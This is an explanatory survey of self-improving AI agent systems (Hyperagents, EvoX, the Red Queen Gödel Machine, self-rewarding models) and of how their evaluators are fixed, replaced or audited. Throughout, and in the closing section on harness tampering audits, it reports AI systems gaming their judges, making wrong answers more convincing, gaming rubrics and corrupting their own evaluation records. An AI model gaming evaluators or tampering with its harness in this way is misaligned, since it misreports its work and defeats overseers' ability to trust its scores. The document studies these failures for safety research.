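The test for entering the archive was the same in every version of the algorithm, though it isn't on this list. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says the experiments "do not achieve full openness" because people fixed the tasks, parent selection and evaluation. That is accurate for the main experiments.

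### Results with a fixed selection rule

In the main experiments, the agents worked on two tasks in the same run. One was to predict whether a machine learning conference had accepted a paper. The other was to write a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while it learns. The agents practiced with a robot that had to walk forward, and the final test was to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, wrote the edits. Each method had five runs of 100 turns, and these are the median scores on the final tests:

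| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents with the first meta agent making all edits | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 exaggerates the improvement in judgment. The starting agent scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format, so the evaluator could not read them. During one run, an agent that accepted 99 percent of the papers was right 49 percent of the time. An agent with no judgment could therefore score about 0.5 once it had fixed the format.

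The format also affected the robot task. To save money, the loop first gave each agent a short test on both tasks. An agent that got no paper reviews right in that test received zeros for all the remaining work, including the robot task. An agent that wrote much better reward functions could therefore get almost no credit for them until some version learned to answer "accept" or "reject" properly.

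With a frozen meta agent, most runs never got past this problem. That is good evidence that editing the meta agent helped, but the frozen version was a weak baseline because nothing prompted it to check the results when it made edits. In the full system, the meta agents soon added code to read past results and put a summary in their own instructions. The Darwin Gödel Machine also did much better once people adapted its instructions to the tasks, and the difference between that version and Hyperagents was not statistically significant. The agents may therefore have mainly saved people the work of writing a good meta agent.

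Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a meta agent that had developed on these two tasks would be useful on a third, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They took one hyperagent from each run, choosing agents whose descendants had improved quickly. They then let its meta agent produce 50 new task agents, without any further changes to the meta agent itself. The score was the gain on the final test from the starting task agent to the best new one:

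| What they transferred | Gain in each of the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

The benefit appeared in every run, and nearly all of it came from the meta agent. The score of 0.630 is close to the 0.670 that an expert-designed grader reached on the same test. But the starting agent again failed on format, and the experiment doesn't separate learning to answer in the right format from learning to grade well. A fresh system that could keep editing its meta agent reached 0.610 after 200 turns, compared with 0.640 for one that began with a transferred hyperagent.

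Hyperagents did about as well on coding as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which was already strong there. Hyperagents' score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent. Xie, Xu and Jiang (*Predict Before You Modify*, 2026) later ran Hyperagents for 40 turns and got a smaller gain on unseen tasks, a median of 5.4 percentage points over a starting score of 16.3 percent.

Some of the meta agents' additions let them informally influence which agents to build on. One meta agent created a memory file recording that generation 55 was the most accurate at paper review, at 63 percent, but too harsh, while generation 64 was better balanced at 61 percent. It planned to combine the two. The fixed formula determined which agent's code the next child would start from, but that parent could read the whole archive and borrow ideas from any agent in it.

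### Handing over parent selection

For the appendix experiment, Zhang and colleagues made the selection code part of the editable program. At first it picked parents at random, with an equal chance for every agent. Each turn then went as follows:

1. The loop finds the agent that entered the archive most recently.
2. That agent's selection code picks one or more parents from the whole archive.
3. Each parent's meta agent writes a child, and may rewrite the selection code as it does so.
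4. The fixed evaluator tests the child.
5. If the child compiles, it enters the archive with its score, and its selection code picks the next parents.

Hyperagents compares this version with one that always picked agents at random and one that used the handcrafted rule from the main experiments. The handcrafted rule is close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula, but its midpoint is the average of the top three scores instead of a fixed 0.5. Each version had five runs. The scores below are averages of the final test scores for paper review and robot reward design. The starting agent scored 0.030.

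| Parent selection | Median score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Random at first, then rewritten by the agents | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Handcrafted | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

The intervals overlap, and none of the differences is statistically significant. *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*, in The Decoder, reports that the self-written rules beat random selection, but this is true only of the medians.

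However, this experiment had little chance of producing a significant result. Zhang and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares runs in pairs. With five pairs, the p-value can fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the test is one-sided and one method wins all five.

The intervals are more informative than the test. With only five runs, such an interval normally spans the lowest to the highest result. If so, at least three runs with self-written rules beat every random run, but at least one did worse than every random run. At least three handcrafted runs beat every run with self-written rules, but the worst of all fifteen runs was also handcrafted. So rewriting the rule probably helped in most runs, though not reliably, and the handcrafted rule was probably still better overall.

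Even with random selection, the score rose from 0.030 to 0.428. In these runs, the choice of selection rule mattered less than having an archive and a meta agent that could improve.

### The rules the agents wrote

In every run, the agents replaced random selection within the first few turns with a version of the *upper confidence bound*, or UCB. Statisticians and computer scientists developed this method for problems like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. A player who always uses the machine with the best record so far may never discover a better one, so the method adds a bonus for machines that the player has seldom tried. In the agents' version, the rating of agent $i$ was

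$$U_i = \hat{s}_i + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n_i+1}}$$

where $\hat{s}_i$ is the agent's score after rescaling, $n_i$ is the number of its children, $N$ is the number of children in the whole archive, and $w$ is a weight that determines how much exploration counts.

Suppose that there are only two candidates, X with a rescaled score of 0.50 and Z with 0.20, and that $w$ is 1. (To keep the example short, their children don't become candidates.) After X has had two children and Z none, $N$ is 2. X's rating is $0.50 + \sqrt{\ln 3/3}$, or 1.11, and Z's is $0.20 + \sqrt{\ln 3/1}$, or 1.25, so Z becomes the parent although its score is much lower. The first six choices are:

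| Children of X | Children of Z | Rating of X | Rating of Z | Next parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | X |
| 1 | 0 | 1.09 | 1.03 | X |
| 2 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.25 | Z |
| 2 | 1 | 1.18 | 1.03 | X |
| 3 | 1 | 1.13 | 1.10 | X |
| 4 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.15 | Z |

X gets about two turns for every one of Z's, but this ratio depends heavily on the weight $w$. If $w$ were 0.1 instead of 1, X would have nearly 10,000 children before Z got a turn, and a whole run produces only about a hundred agents.

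The agents also wrote rules that choose at random but favor higher scores. These rules used the *softmax* function, which makes an agent's chance of selection proportional to $e^{s/T}$, where $s$ is the agent's score and $T$ is called the temperature. X would be the parent about 95 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.1, and about 57 percent of the time at a temperature of 1. Later versions changed the temperature during the run, depending on the archive's size and recent progress.

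Some rules combined many such ideas. One added bonuses for little-used agents, diversity and recent agents to the score, then multiplied the total by another bonus for the best performers. Several runs also tried to detect stagnation. One version multiplied the exploration weight by 1.4 when the variance of the scores fell below 0.01. Variance is an imperfect sign of stagnation, because scores can be close together while all of them are rising. If the code kept the new weight between turns, ten such turns in a row would multiply it by about 29.

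Zhang and colleagues think the self-written rules fell short because of this complexity. The agents reliably produced reasonable components, but the components were sensitive to their settings, and the agents didn't consistently combine them into a strong rule.

The experiment is also weak evidence that the agents can discover new ways to search. UCB and softmax selection are in standard textbooks, so both were almost certainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data. The agents adopted UCB early in each run, when they had little evidence about which rules worked in this archive, so they were probably recalling a known method. Choosing a suitable method without help is still useful. However, the agents started from random selection, which is easy to improve on. A harder test would start from the handcrafted rule and see whether the agents could improve it.

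In notes on the code that Zhang and colleagues released, the developer zby writes that when parent selection is editable, the program instructs the agent to aim for a strategy that preserves diversity and keeps potential stepping stones. If the experiment used the same instructions, the agents added diversity bonuses partly because they had been told to preserve diversity.

### The newest agent decides

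This design does not directly measure whether a selection rule is good. An agent's score depends only on how well its task agent does, so even an excellent selection rule does not raise that score. Each rule is in force only until the next child enters the archive, and one turn is too short to show whether it works. As in Gödel Agent, the language model's judgment determines whether a rule survives, although the model can look through the archive for evidence.

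The newest agent may also be a bad one. A child only has to compile to enter the archive, so an agent that failed every task could choose the next parents.

A good selection rule can be lost by accident. Suppose the newest agent uses UCB to choose a parent, and UCB selects an old agent whose code still picks parents at random. Unless the old agent's meta agent changes that code, its child will pick the next parent at random. A bad rule can be lost the same way if it sometimes selects parents from other branches.

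A rule that always picked the newest agent would be harder to get rid of. Each child would normally inherit the rule, become the newest agent and select itself. The archive would still exist, but the search would follow a single line, like the version without an archive that scored 0.0 and 0.116 in the main experiments. An agent could also write a rule that favored its own descendants regardless of their scores, and those descendants would tend to carry the same rule. Zhang and colleagues report no such case, and a meta agent that noticed the problem could fix it. But the published algorithm does not test a new selection rule before using it, and cannot restore an earlier rule if the new one does badly.

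### Judging a selection rule by its results

*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of system that does test its search rules. It uses a language model to solve optimization problems, such as packing circles into a square. The model can also rewrite the search strategy, which determines which earlier solutions to build on and what kind of change to request, but the system doesn't modify itself more generally.

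Each strategy stays in use for a window of $W$ attempts, usually a tenth of the budget. The system then gives the strategy a score:

$$J = \frac{(s_{\text{end}} - s_{\text{start}})\,\log(1+s_{\text{start}})}{\sqrt{W}}$$

Here $s_{\text{start}}$ and $s_{\text{end}}$ are the best solution scores before and after the window. The logarithm gives more credit for progress from a high starting score, where gains are usually harder. It also means that a strategy gets no credit for progress from a score of zero. If progress falls below a threshold, the model writes a new strategy based on the records of earlier ones. The new strategy has to pass a validity check before it takes over, and the system keeps all the solutions it has found.

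In one run, the task was to filter noise from a signal. The system began with random selection, switched to refining the best solution, and then switched to combining solutions with different strengths, which produced the largest gain. It later used UCB, first to try bold changes and then to make small adjustments. The final score was 34.1 percent higher than with random selection throughout.

Liu and colleagues tested EvoX on 196 problems, and on most of them it beat three existing systems with fixed or mostly fixed strategies. Those systems also differ from EvoX in other ways, so a test on a single geometry problem gives a cleaner comparison. EvoX started from each of four fixed strategies, and each time it found better solutions than that strategy found alone.

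So a language model can write search rules that beat handcrafted ones, at least for this type of problem. EvoX also addresses the cost problem that led the Darwin Gödel Machine's designers to keep their loop fixed, because it can try up to ten strategies in one run of 100 attempts. This makes comparisons between strategies noisier, because each strategy inherits the solutions that earlier ones found. Self-modifying agents are also more expensive to test than circle packings, and nobody seems to have tried this scoring method on them.

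Xie and colleagues kept the Hyperagents rule for choosing parents but made a different part of the loop editable, a forecasting program that predicts how a proposed edit will change the results on each task before the edit is tested. If the forecast is worse than the parent's score, the meta agent gets one chance to revise the edit. The meta agents can rewrite the forecasting program, but a new version replaces the current one only if it predicts the results of later edits more accurately.

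With the forecasts, the median gain on unseen coding tasks was 13.3 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for ordinary Hyperagents. The forecasts used extra tokens, but the version with them still did better when both had the same token budget. As with EvoX's strategies, the agents could rewrite a part of the loop, but whether the rewrite was kept depended on results from a test they couldn't edit.

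### Why the scoring stayed fixed

People controlled the evaluator in all the Hyperagents experiments, including the one in which the system could edit parent selection. A score of 0.49 therefore meant the same thing in every run, so the three selection rules could be compared.

Zhang and colleagues give safety and preventing evaluation gaming as further reasons. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people or systems optimize it. They kept the final test tasks hidden from their agents, but acknowledge that this doesn't stop agents from exploiting weaknesses in the training tasks. They recommend using varied tests, replacing them regularly, adding other measures of performance and maintaining human oversight.

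A fixed evaluator also preserves its designers' mistakes. In paper review, the score measures agreement with past conference decisions, not the quality of a review. If those decisions were biased, an agent could raise its score by learning the bias. Zhang and colleagues suggest this might help people notice such biases, but warn that it could also worsen their effects.

Hyperagents reports that improvement leveled off within a few hundred turns, and suggests that the fixed tasks and scoring may have been partly responsible. For later systems, it proposes letting the tasks, evaluators and search strategy develop along with the agents, and eventually opening the execution environment and even the hardware to change. The paper describes its parent-selection experiment as preliminary evidence that such extensions are feasible, but the experiment supports this only for the search strategy, because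 the agents could not change the scoring.

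## The Red Queen Gödel Machine: replacing the evaluator during the run

The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets evaluators develop along with the agents, an approach *Hyperagents* suggests for later systems. Iacob and colleagues, most of them at the University of Cambridge, published the design in June 2026 and revised it that October. They named it after the Red Queen hypothesis, biologist Leigh Van Valen's 1973 argument that species must keep evolving because their competitors do.

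One control run in the Red Queen Gödel Machine paper shows why a system might need a new evaluator. A fixed AI reviewer judged papers by an AI writer, and by the end it accepted all 75 papers used for scoring. After that, the score could not distinguish the writer from a better one.

A stricter reviewer would solve this, but the system needs a safe way to choose one. If it chose the reviewer that gave writers the highest scores, it would choose the most lenient one. *DecoEvo*, which describes a system with evolving scoring rubrics, also warns that apparent progress can come from a rubric that is easier to satisfy. To avoid this, the Red Queen Gödel Machine chooses evaluators by their accuracy on an anchor of examples with known answers.

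### One epoch

Each member of the archive is a workspace, a single codebase containing several agents. In the paper-writing experiment, these are a writer, a reviewer and a meta agent that can edit all three. The writer produces a paper from a title and an abstract. The reviewer's anchor is a set of 100 real papers, half accepted and half rejected.

The run consists of epochs, which go as follows:

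1. The loop freezes a copy of the current reviewer. This copy judges every writer until the epoch ends.
2. The loop picks a parent by the pooled results of its descendants, as in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, and the parent's meta agent writes a child.
3. Between edits, the loop tests workspaces in the archive. The frozen reviewer judges a paper by the workspace's writer, or the workspace's own reviewer judges a paper from the anchor. Both kinds of result count toward the workspace's score.
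4. At the end of the epoch, the loop compares the frozen reviewer with reviewers from the archive on the anchor. The best one takes over, and the current one stays if there is a tie.
5. If the reviewer has changed, the loop erases every score that depended on the old one.

The meta agents can see results on a separate set of training papers but never on the anchor. This makes it harder for them to write a reviewer that has memorized the anchor's answers. The final test is on a third set of papers, which the search never uses.

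### Choosing an evaluator from limited evidence

Candidates may have attempted different numbers of anchor items, so raw accuracy would favor reviewers with a few lucky results. The loop uses a more cautious score. If evaluator $e$ has made $S_e$ correct and $F_e$ incorrect decisions, its score is

$$BB_\epsilon(e) = \text{Quantile}_\epsilon\big[\text{Beta}(1+S_e,\; 1+F_e)\big]$$

The Beta distribution represents how plausible each possible accuracy is given these results. The experiments set $\epsilon$ to 0.05, so the true accuracy exceeds the score with 95 percent probability, provided every accuracy was equally plausible beforehand.

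| Correct decisions | Raw accuracy | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.616 |
| 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.729 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.725 |
| 81 of 100 | 0.81 | 0.736 |

An evaluator that gets 16 of 20 decisions right scores much lower than one that gets 80 of 100 right, although both are right 80 percent of the time. A challenger with only 20 decisions would need to get 18 right to overtake an incumbent with 80 out of 100.

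Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) write in *who evaluates the evaluator*, a blog post about the system, that a challenger wins only when they are fairly sure it is statistically better. The actual rule is weaker. A challenger with 81 correct out of 100 replaces an incumbent with 80 out of 100, a difference that could easily be luck. A challenger with 80 out of 100 also replaces an incumbent with 16 out of 20, just because the challenger has taken more tests.

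The paper does prove a limit on how much a replacement can cost. Let $Q(e)$ be an evaluator's exact accuracy on the whole anchor, and suppose that every candidate's score is within $\eta$ of its $Q$. Then

$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \;\geq\; Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta$$

For example, suppose $\eta$ is 0.05, the incumbent's exact accuracy is 0.79 and the challenger's is 0.70. If the incumbent scores 0.74 and the challenger scores 0.75, the worse evaluator takes over and exact accuracy falls by 0.09, just within the limit of 0.10. If the loop tested every candidate on the entire anchor and compared exact accuracies, each replacement would be an improvement.

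With few tests, the limit allows large losses. If an evaluator has an exact accuracy of 0.80 and gets 16 of 20 decisions right, its score is 0.184 below its exact accuracy, so $\eta$ must be at least 0.184 and the guarantee permits a loss of 0.37. More importantly, the guarantee covers only accuracy on the anchor, not on new papers, and the reviewer's anchor contains none of the AI-written papers the reviewer will have to judge in the next epoch. The guarantee also doesn't imply that the writers get better.

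### Why the old scores have to go

Suppose workspaces A and B each have 50 results from their writers and 50 from their reviewers. The old reviewer accepted 45 of A's papers and 30 of B's. On the anchor, A's reviewer was right 30 times and B's 40 times. A stricter reviewer then replaces the old one and judges ten new papers from each writer. It accepts two of A's and five of B's.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
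| Before the replacement | 75/100 = 0.75 | 70/100 = 0.70 |
| After ten new verdicts, old ones kept | 77/110 = 0.70 | 75/110 = 0.68 |
| After ten new verdicts, old ones erased | 32/60 = 0.53 | 45/60 = 0.75 |

If the loop keeps the old verdicts, A still leads, because its favorable verdicts came from a reviewer that is no longer in use. Erasing the old verdicts puts B ahead. The anchor results remain because they never depended on the frozen reviewer.

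Iacob and colleagues tested the effect of erasure by comparing the archive's ranking before and after each replacement. A rank correlation of 1 means the order didn't change. With erasure, the correlation settled well below 1. In a control run without erasure, it stayed at 0.90 or higher, and the evaluator eventually stopped changing.

So a new evaluator has little influence unless the loop erases the old scores. But the control doesn't show that erasure produces better agents. The final reviewer scored 95.0 percent on the anchor with erasure and 92.9 percent without it, and the margins of error were more than ten points.

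Erasure wastes earlier work, so the loop can replace the evaluator only at checkpoints, after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 8,192 of the run's 12,288 tests. Redoing every earlier test at each checkpoint would require about 16,000 repeats in total, compared with about 75 million if the loop did so after every test. In practice, it retests an old workspace only if the search returns to it.

### A reviewer in addition to tests

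Tests can already measure coding agents' work. For these experiments, Iacob and colleagues added an AI reviewer that reads each patch (a proposed code change) and accepts or rejects it. The reviewer's anchor for DeepSWE consists of patches by other models that had passed or failed the benchmark's tests. The baseline combines Hyperagents with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search rule and keeps its evaluator fixed.

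| Unseen tasks | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, low reasoning effort (28 tasks) | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSWE, medium effort (28 tasks) | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| DeepSWE, high effort (28 tasks) | 82.1% | 85.7% |
| Polyglot (166 tasks) | 69.9% | 71.7% |

The methods differed by only two tasks in the main DeepSWE result, 23 against 21, and by three on Polyglot, with only one run per method on each benchmark. The fixed-evaluator search had time to catch up on DeepSWE, since the Red Queen search found its winning coder after 587 million tokens. The fixed-evaluator search found its best coder after 429 million tokens and nothing better in the next two billion.

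It is unclear how much the changing reviewer contributed to that winner. The loop replaced the DeepSWE reviewer 11 times, but only three times before it produced the winning coder. Until the last replacement, the reviewers accepted nearly every patch, including more than 80 percent of those that failed the tests. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that such reviewers gave the search almost no signal.

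The extra role may also have helped because work on one role could improve the other. Of the accepted edits that changed code, 83 percent affected code that the coder and reviewer shared or changed both roles. Some edits in the winning lineage don't depend on a good frozen reviewer, including a checklist of the task's requirements and an instruction to add new regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken existing behavior.

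These records also show that a high anchor score did not guarantee useful verdicts during the search. The reviewer with the second-highest anchor score accepted 92 percent of both passing and failing patches, so its verdicts did not distinguish between them. The final reviewer did better. On 337 patches that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 19 percent of the failing ones, compared with the earlier reviewer's 85 percent. But it also accepted only 47 percent of the passing ones, compared with the earlier reviewer's 89 percent.

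The same epoch structure can change the tasks without changing the judge. In a version of the four-legged robot experiment from Hyperagents, the loop added obstacles to the walking task as the run went on. All five runs produced a robot that could jump in the final test, compared with three of five runs without the obstacles.

### Papers and proofs

Writers and provers have no anchor of their own. During the search, a writer's score depends on what the frozen reviewer accepts, so scores from different epochs aren't comparable. For the final comparison, each writer produced 100 papers from unseen titles and abstracts, and four AI reviewers judged them. The middle columns show the percentage that each reviewer accepted:

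| Writer | Search tokens | Sakana AI's prompt | Hyperagents reviewer | Fixed-evaluator reviewer | Red Queen reviewer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed evaluator | 42.5M | 1 | 12 | 64 | 10 | 21.8 |
| Red Queen, similar cost | 44.6M | 2 | 43 | 81 | 29 | 38.8 |
| Red Queen, best | 221.8M | 5 | 40 | 86 | 31 | 40.5 |

One of the judges comes from the same search as the winning writers, so it may be biased toward them. Without that judge, the best Red Queen writer still leads by 43.7 to 25.7 percent.

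A more serious problem is that all four reviewers are GPT-5.5 with different instructions and code, and GPT-5.5 also wrote the papers. The reviewers' acceptance rates for the best writer range from 5 to 86 percent, so the average depends heavily on which reviewers are on the panel. No human expert judged the papers, so the experiment shows that the writers became better at producing papers that GPT-5.5 reviewers accept, but not whether the papers were better.

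The results on Olympiad proofs are closer. Three AI graders marked each prover's solutions to 20 problems on a scale from 0 to 7:

| Prover | Mean grade | Full credit | Mean grade without the Red Queen grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline built by hand | 4.07 | 55.0% | 4.08 |
| Fixed evaluator | 3.73 | 45.0% | 3.60 |
| Red Queen, lower-cost version | 3.73 | 45.0% | 3.63 |
| Red Queen, best | 4.33 | 48.3% | 4.03 |

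The mean grades have standard errors of about 0.4, so none of these differences is clear. The best Red Queen prover has the highest mean only if the panel includes the grader from its own search. That grader gave full credit to 12 of the prover's 20 proofs, while the other two gave full credit to 8 and 9. All three graders gave full credit to 11 proofs from the hand-built pipeline.

This pattern is consistent with the prover having learned to satisfy the grader it developed with. Alternatively, the Red Queen grader may recognize good proofs that the other graders miss, since it agreed with human grades more often than they did on a separate test. Twenty problems are too few to decide between these explanations.

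A cheaper experiment compared the full system with versions that had parts removed. The full system's best prover averaged 3.60, compared with 2.64 when the evaluator never changed. Another search with a fixed evaluator reached 3.05. The 95 percent intervals extend about a point either way, so they overlap.

### Reviewers that favored AI-written papers

The best reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted 45 percent of the human-written papers in the final test. It accepted 64 to 86 percent of the AI-written papers, depending on the writer, which is 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate for human-written ones. The anchor could not reveal this bias because it contains only human-written papers.

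Iacob and colleagues addressed the problem with an *adversarial pool*. When a new reviewer takes over, the loop collects the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted. Candidates for the next replacement earn credit for rejecting them:

$$Q_P(e) = \frac{p_+(e)}{2} + \frac{p_-(e)}{4} + \frac{r_P(e)}{4}$$

Here $p_+$ is the share of good anchor papers that the reviewer accepts, $p_-$ is the share of bad ones it rejects, and $r_P$ is the share of the pool it rejects. Suppose one reviewer has rates of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.20, and a stricter one has 0.80, 0.85 and 0.70. The first scores 0.70 and the second 0.79, so the stricter reviewer wins although it is slightly less accurate on the anchor papers. A reviewer that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0.50.

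The resulting reviewer accepted 32 percent of the human-written papers and 29 to 31 percent of those from the Red Queen writers. Its accuracy on human-written papers was 80 percent, compared with 84 percent for the reviewer it replaced and 88 percent for the best from the fixed-evaluator search. Half of the human-written papers had actually been accepted, so some of the lost accuracy came from wrongly rejecting human authors' work.

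Every AI-written paper in the pool also counts as a mistake by the old reviewer, so the new reviewer gets credit for rejecting any that are good. Equal acceptance rates would be fair only if the two groups were equally good, and nobody has measured that.

When the pool changes, the standard for choosing evaluators changes too. The guarantee about replacements then holds only for the current pool, and comparisons across epochs must also allow for how much the standard has changed.

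### What the system couldn't edit

The meta agents could rewrite the evaluators' prompts and code, including how a reviewer gathers evidence. They could also edit their own tools and instructions. People wrote the anchors, the scoring and orchestration code, the rule for replacing evaluators and the checkpoint schedule. A meta agent could therefore write a new evaluator but could not decide whether it replaced the current one.

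In *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026) classify the Red Queen Gödel Machine as a step beyond Gödel Agent and Hyperagents because its agents and evaluators adapt to each other while a meta agent guides later changes. The evaluators do adapt, but the rule that chooses between them is fixed, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's loop. Zong and colleagues also warn that rising scores can hide exploitation of an evaluator, and recommend testing such systems with evaluators that were not used in the search.

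The anchor also limits how good an evaluator can become, because one that reproduces the errors in conference decisions or proof grades scores higher than one that corrects them. In their blog post, Iacob and colleagues suggest eventually using the anchor only as a safeguard and adding richer objectives. They describe the adversarial pool as a first example. They call their results early and the searches short, so nobody knows yet whether the benefits would continue over a much longer run.

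### Models that train on their own judgments

Some systems change the evaluator without checking it against outside labels. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues trained a model on its own judgments. The model writes several answers to a question and scores them. It then trains on pairs made from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers (*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, 2026). This training changes the parameters the model uses to judge, so each round has a new evaluator. Yuan and colleagues reported that after three rounds, Llama 2 70B had become better at both following instructions and judging answers.

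A later method called *meta-rewarding* also has the model judge its own judgments, and trains it on the results. According to *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), the model's judgments then agree with those of human evaluators significantly better than under ordinary self-rewarding, but the gains slow in later rounds.

Whether self-rewarding helps depends on how good the judge is at the start. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to give safe answers and used GPT-5 as an outside judge. At first the model's verdicts matched GPT-5's in 84.8 percent of cases, and three rounds of training raised its answer quality from 89.9 to 92.2 percent. When the researchers corrupted some verdicts, lowering agreement to 72.1 percent, answer quality fell by 13.3 points instead.

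They then separated the harm done by the bad verdicts from the harm done by a changing judge. They gave two versions of the model the same first round of training with corrupted verdicts. Answer quality then fell by another 12.8 points when the judge kept changing with the model, but by only 0.1 points when they froze the judge. With much worse starting verdicts, the further losses were 48.8 points with the changing judge and 6.0 with the frozen one.

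This supports the Red Queen Gödel Machine's practice of freezing its evaluator during an epoch. However, a frozen evaluator can still have blind spots that agents learn to exploit. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems, with the model as its own judge. The judge didn't see the correct answers, which Zhou used only to check the results. The output format discouraged written reasoning, which kept the models' accuracy low. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20 percent.

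The model had learned to make its errors more convincing. In a smaller test, Zhou gave the original judge wrong answers from before and after one round of training. It accepted 65 percent of the earlier answers and 89 percent of the later ones. A panel of judges from three model families, which passed an answer only if all three agreed, still accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers. These results are a reason for caution about the Red Queen writers, whose four reviewers all came from one model.

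The gap between the pass rate and true accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so more capable models have less room for this kind of error. When Zhou let the models reason in full, accuracy rose above 75 percent and the gap shrank to 9–13 points. Training on the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts produced almost no gap.

Making the judge commit to its own answer before considering the model's also helped. The judge then accepted 1.2 percent of wrong answers, compared with 71.9 percent when the instructions only told it to rework the problem. This method suits problems with one correct answer, but a scientific paper has no such answer for a reviewer to work out independently and compare.

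A system that monitors only its own judge's output may not detect such failures. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes this problem in systems that use a cheap AI verifier to decide which answers to accept. The usual quality measures all come from the verifier, so they can hold steady or improve while wrongly accepted answers accumulate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds that when a model and its evaluator adapt to each other, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

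Judges can nevertheless improve without new human labels. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) describes an 11-billion-parameter judge of text and images. After four rounds of training on model-generated pairs of answers, it was comparable to Claude 3.5 on one benchmark. But showing this improvement still required a benchmark from outside the training loop.

### How small an anchor can be

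People have to collect an anchor's labels, so its size matters. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the group that built Hyperagents) used an anchor with only ten items. Its system, Double Ratchet, improves an agent's skills and the metric that scores them in the same run. The metric is human-readable and combines small detectors, each for one kind of flaw.

The system searches for combinations of detectors that agree with the ten anchor items and with the consensus on a larger set of unlabeled outputs. A second anchor, withheld from the search, provides an independent check. The Red Queen Gödel Machine instead uses one set of labels to choose evaluators throughout a run and tests them on unseen labels only afterwards.

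The researchers compared Double Ratchet with the same skill-improvement loop guided by correct answers, or by the best available rubric where no correct answers existed. On programming, database query and report-writing tasks, Double Ratchet achieved 88 to 110 percent of that loop's improvement on unseen tasks. When they removed the safeguards based on the anchor, the metric became a detector that no longer measured anything useful.

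The anchor did not prevent every failure. In report writing, the agent developed skills that gamed the rubric, which an independent judge discovered. Adding one detector fixed the metric. A judge that knew the task then preferred the new reports to those from before the run in 77 percent of the pairs where it had a preference.

Ten items can be enough to detect a metric that has stopped working, but they are too few to choose reliably between two good ones. Under the Red Queen Gödel Machine's scoring rule, ten correct decisions out of ten would score 0.76, only slightly more than 80 correct decisions out of 100 would.

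Reference examples can also help during evaluation. *CARE* (2026) describes a training method that revises its scoring rubric when a detector finds that the model is exploiting it. The detector compares the model's answers with anchor responses. Two AI judges both agreed with the detector's decisions in 95.2 percent of cases when it had these responses, and in 65.3 percent when it didn't. On a sample of 200 cases, the anchor responses raised the detector's agreement with human judgments from 67.1 to 99.1 percent.

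## Tampering found in released runs, and a grader kept out of reach

Lenat discovered what H59 was doing because its Worth looked too good, and people discovered the Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers by investigating an agent with a perfect score. An edit that corrupts a record without producing an unusually high score could easily go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the term harness tampering, published an audit in August 2026 that looks for such edits directly. A language model read the code changes that five systems had recorded during their main runs.

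### Testing the auditor

The audit treats everything an agent edits in one turn of the loop as a single change. For each edit it flags, the auditor must name the role affected, such as evaluation or recording, and one of seven obligations that the edit breaks. A stored value must match the result it stands for, a judgment must cover every item it should, an action must stay within its permissions, and a score must belong to the agent version it is attached to. A measurement must also support the conclusion drawn from it, a calculation must follow its procedure, and protected files must stay intact.

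Suppose an agent's code averages its accuracy over 47 tasks instead of 50 because three tasks crashed. This breaks the obligation to cover every item, whether the omission was an attempt to hide the crashes or just a careless loop. The labels depend only on the code before and after the change, not on intent or whether the edit helped the agent.

To measure how well auditors do this job, Wang and colleagues inserted their matched pairs of tampered and benign edits into real changes from Hyperagents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow, a system that searches for good sequences of model calls. They then asked several models to locate the tampered edits:

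| Auditor | Tampered edits located | Benign edits flagged | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
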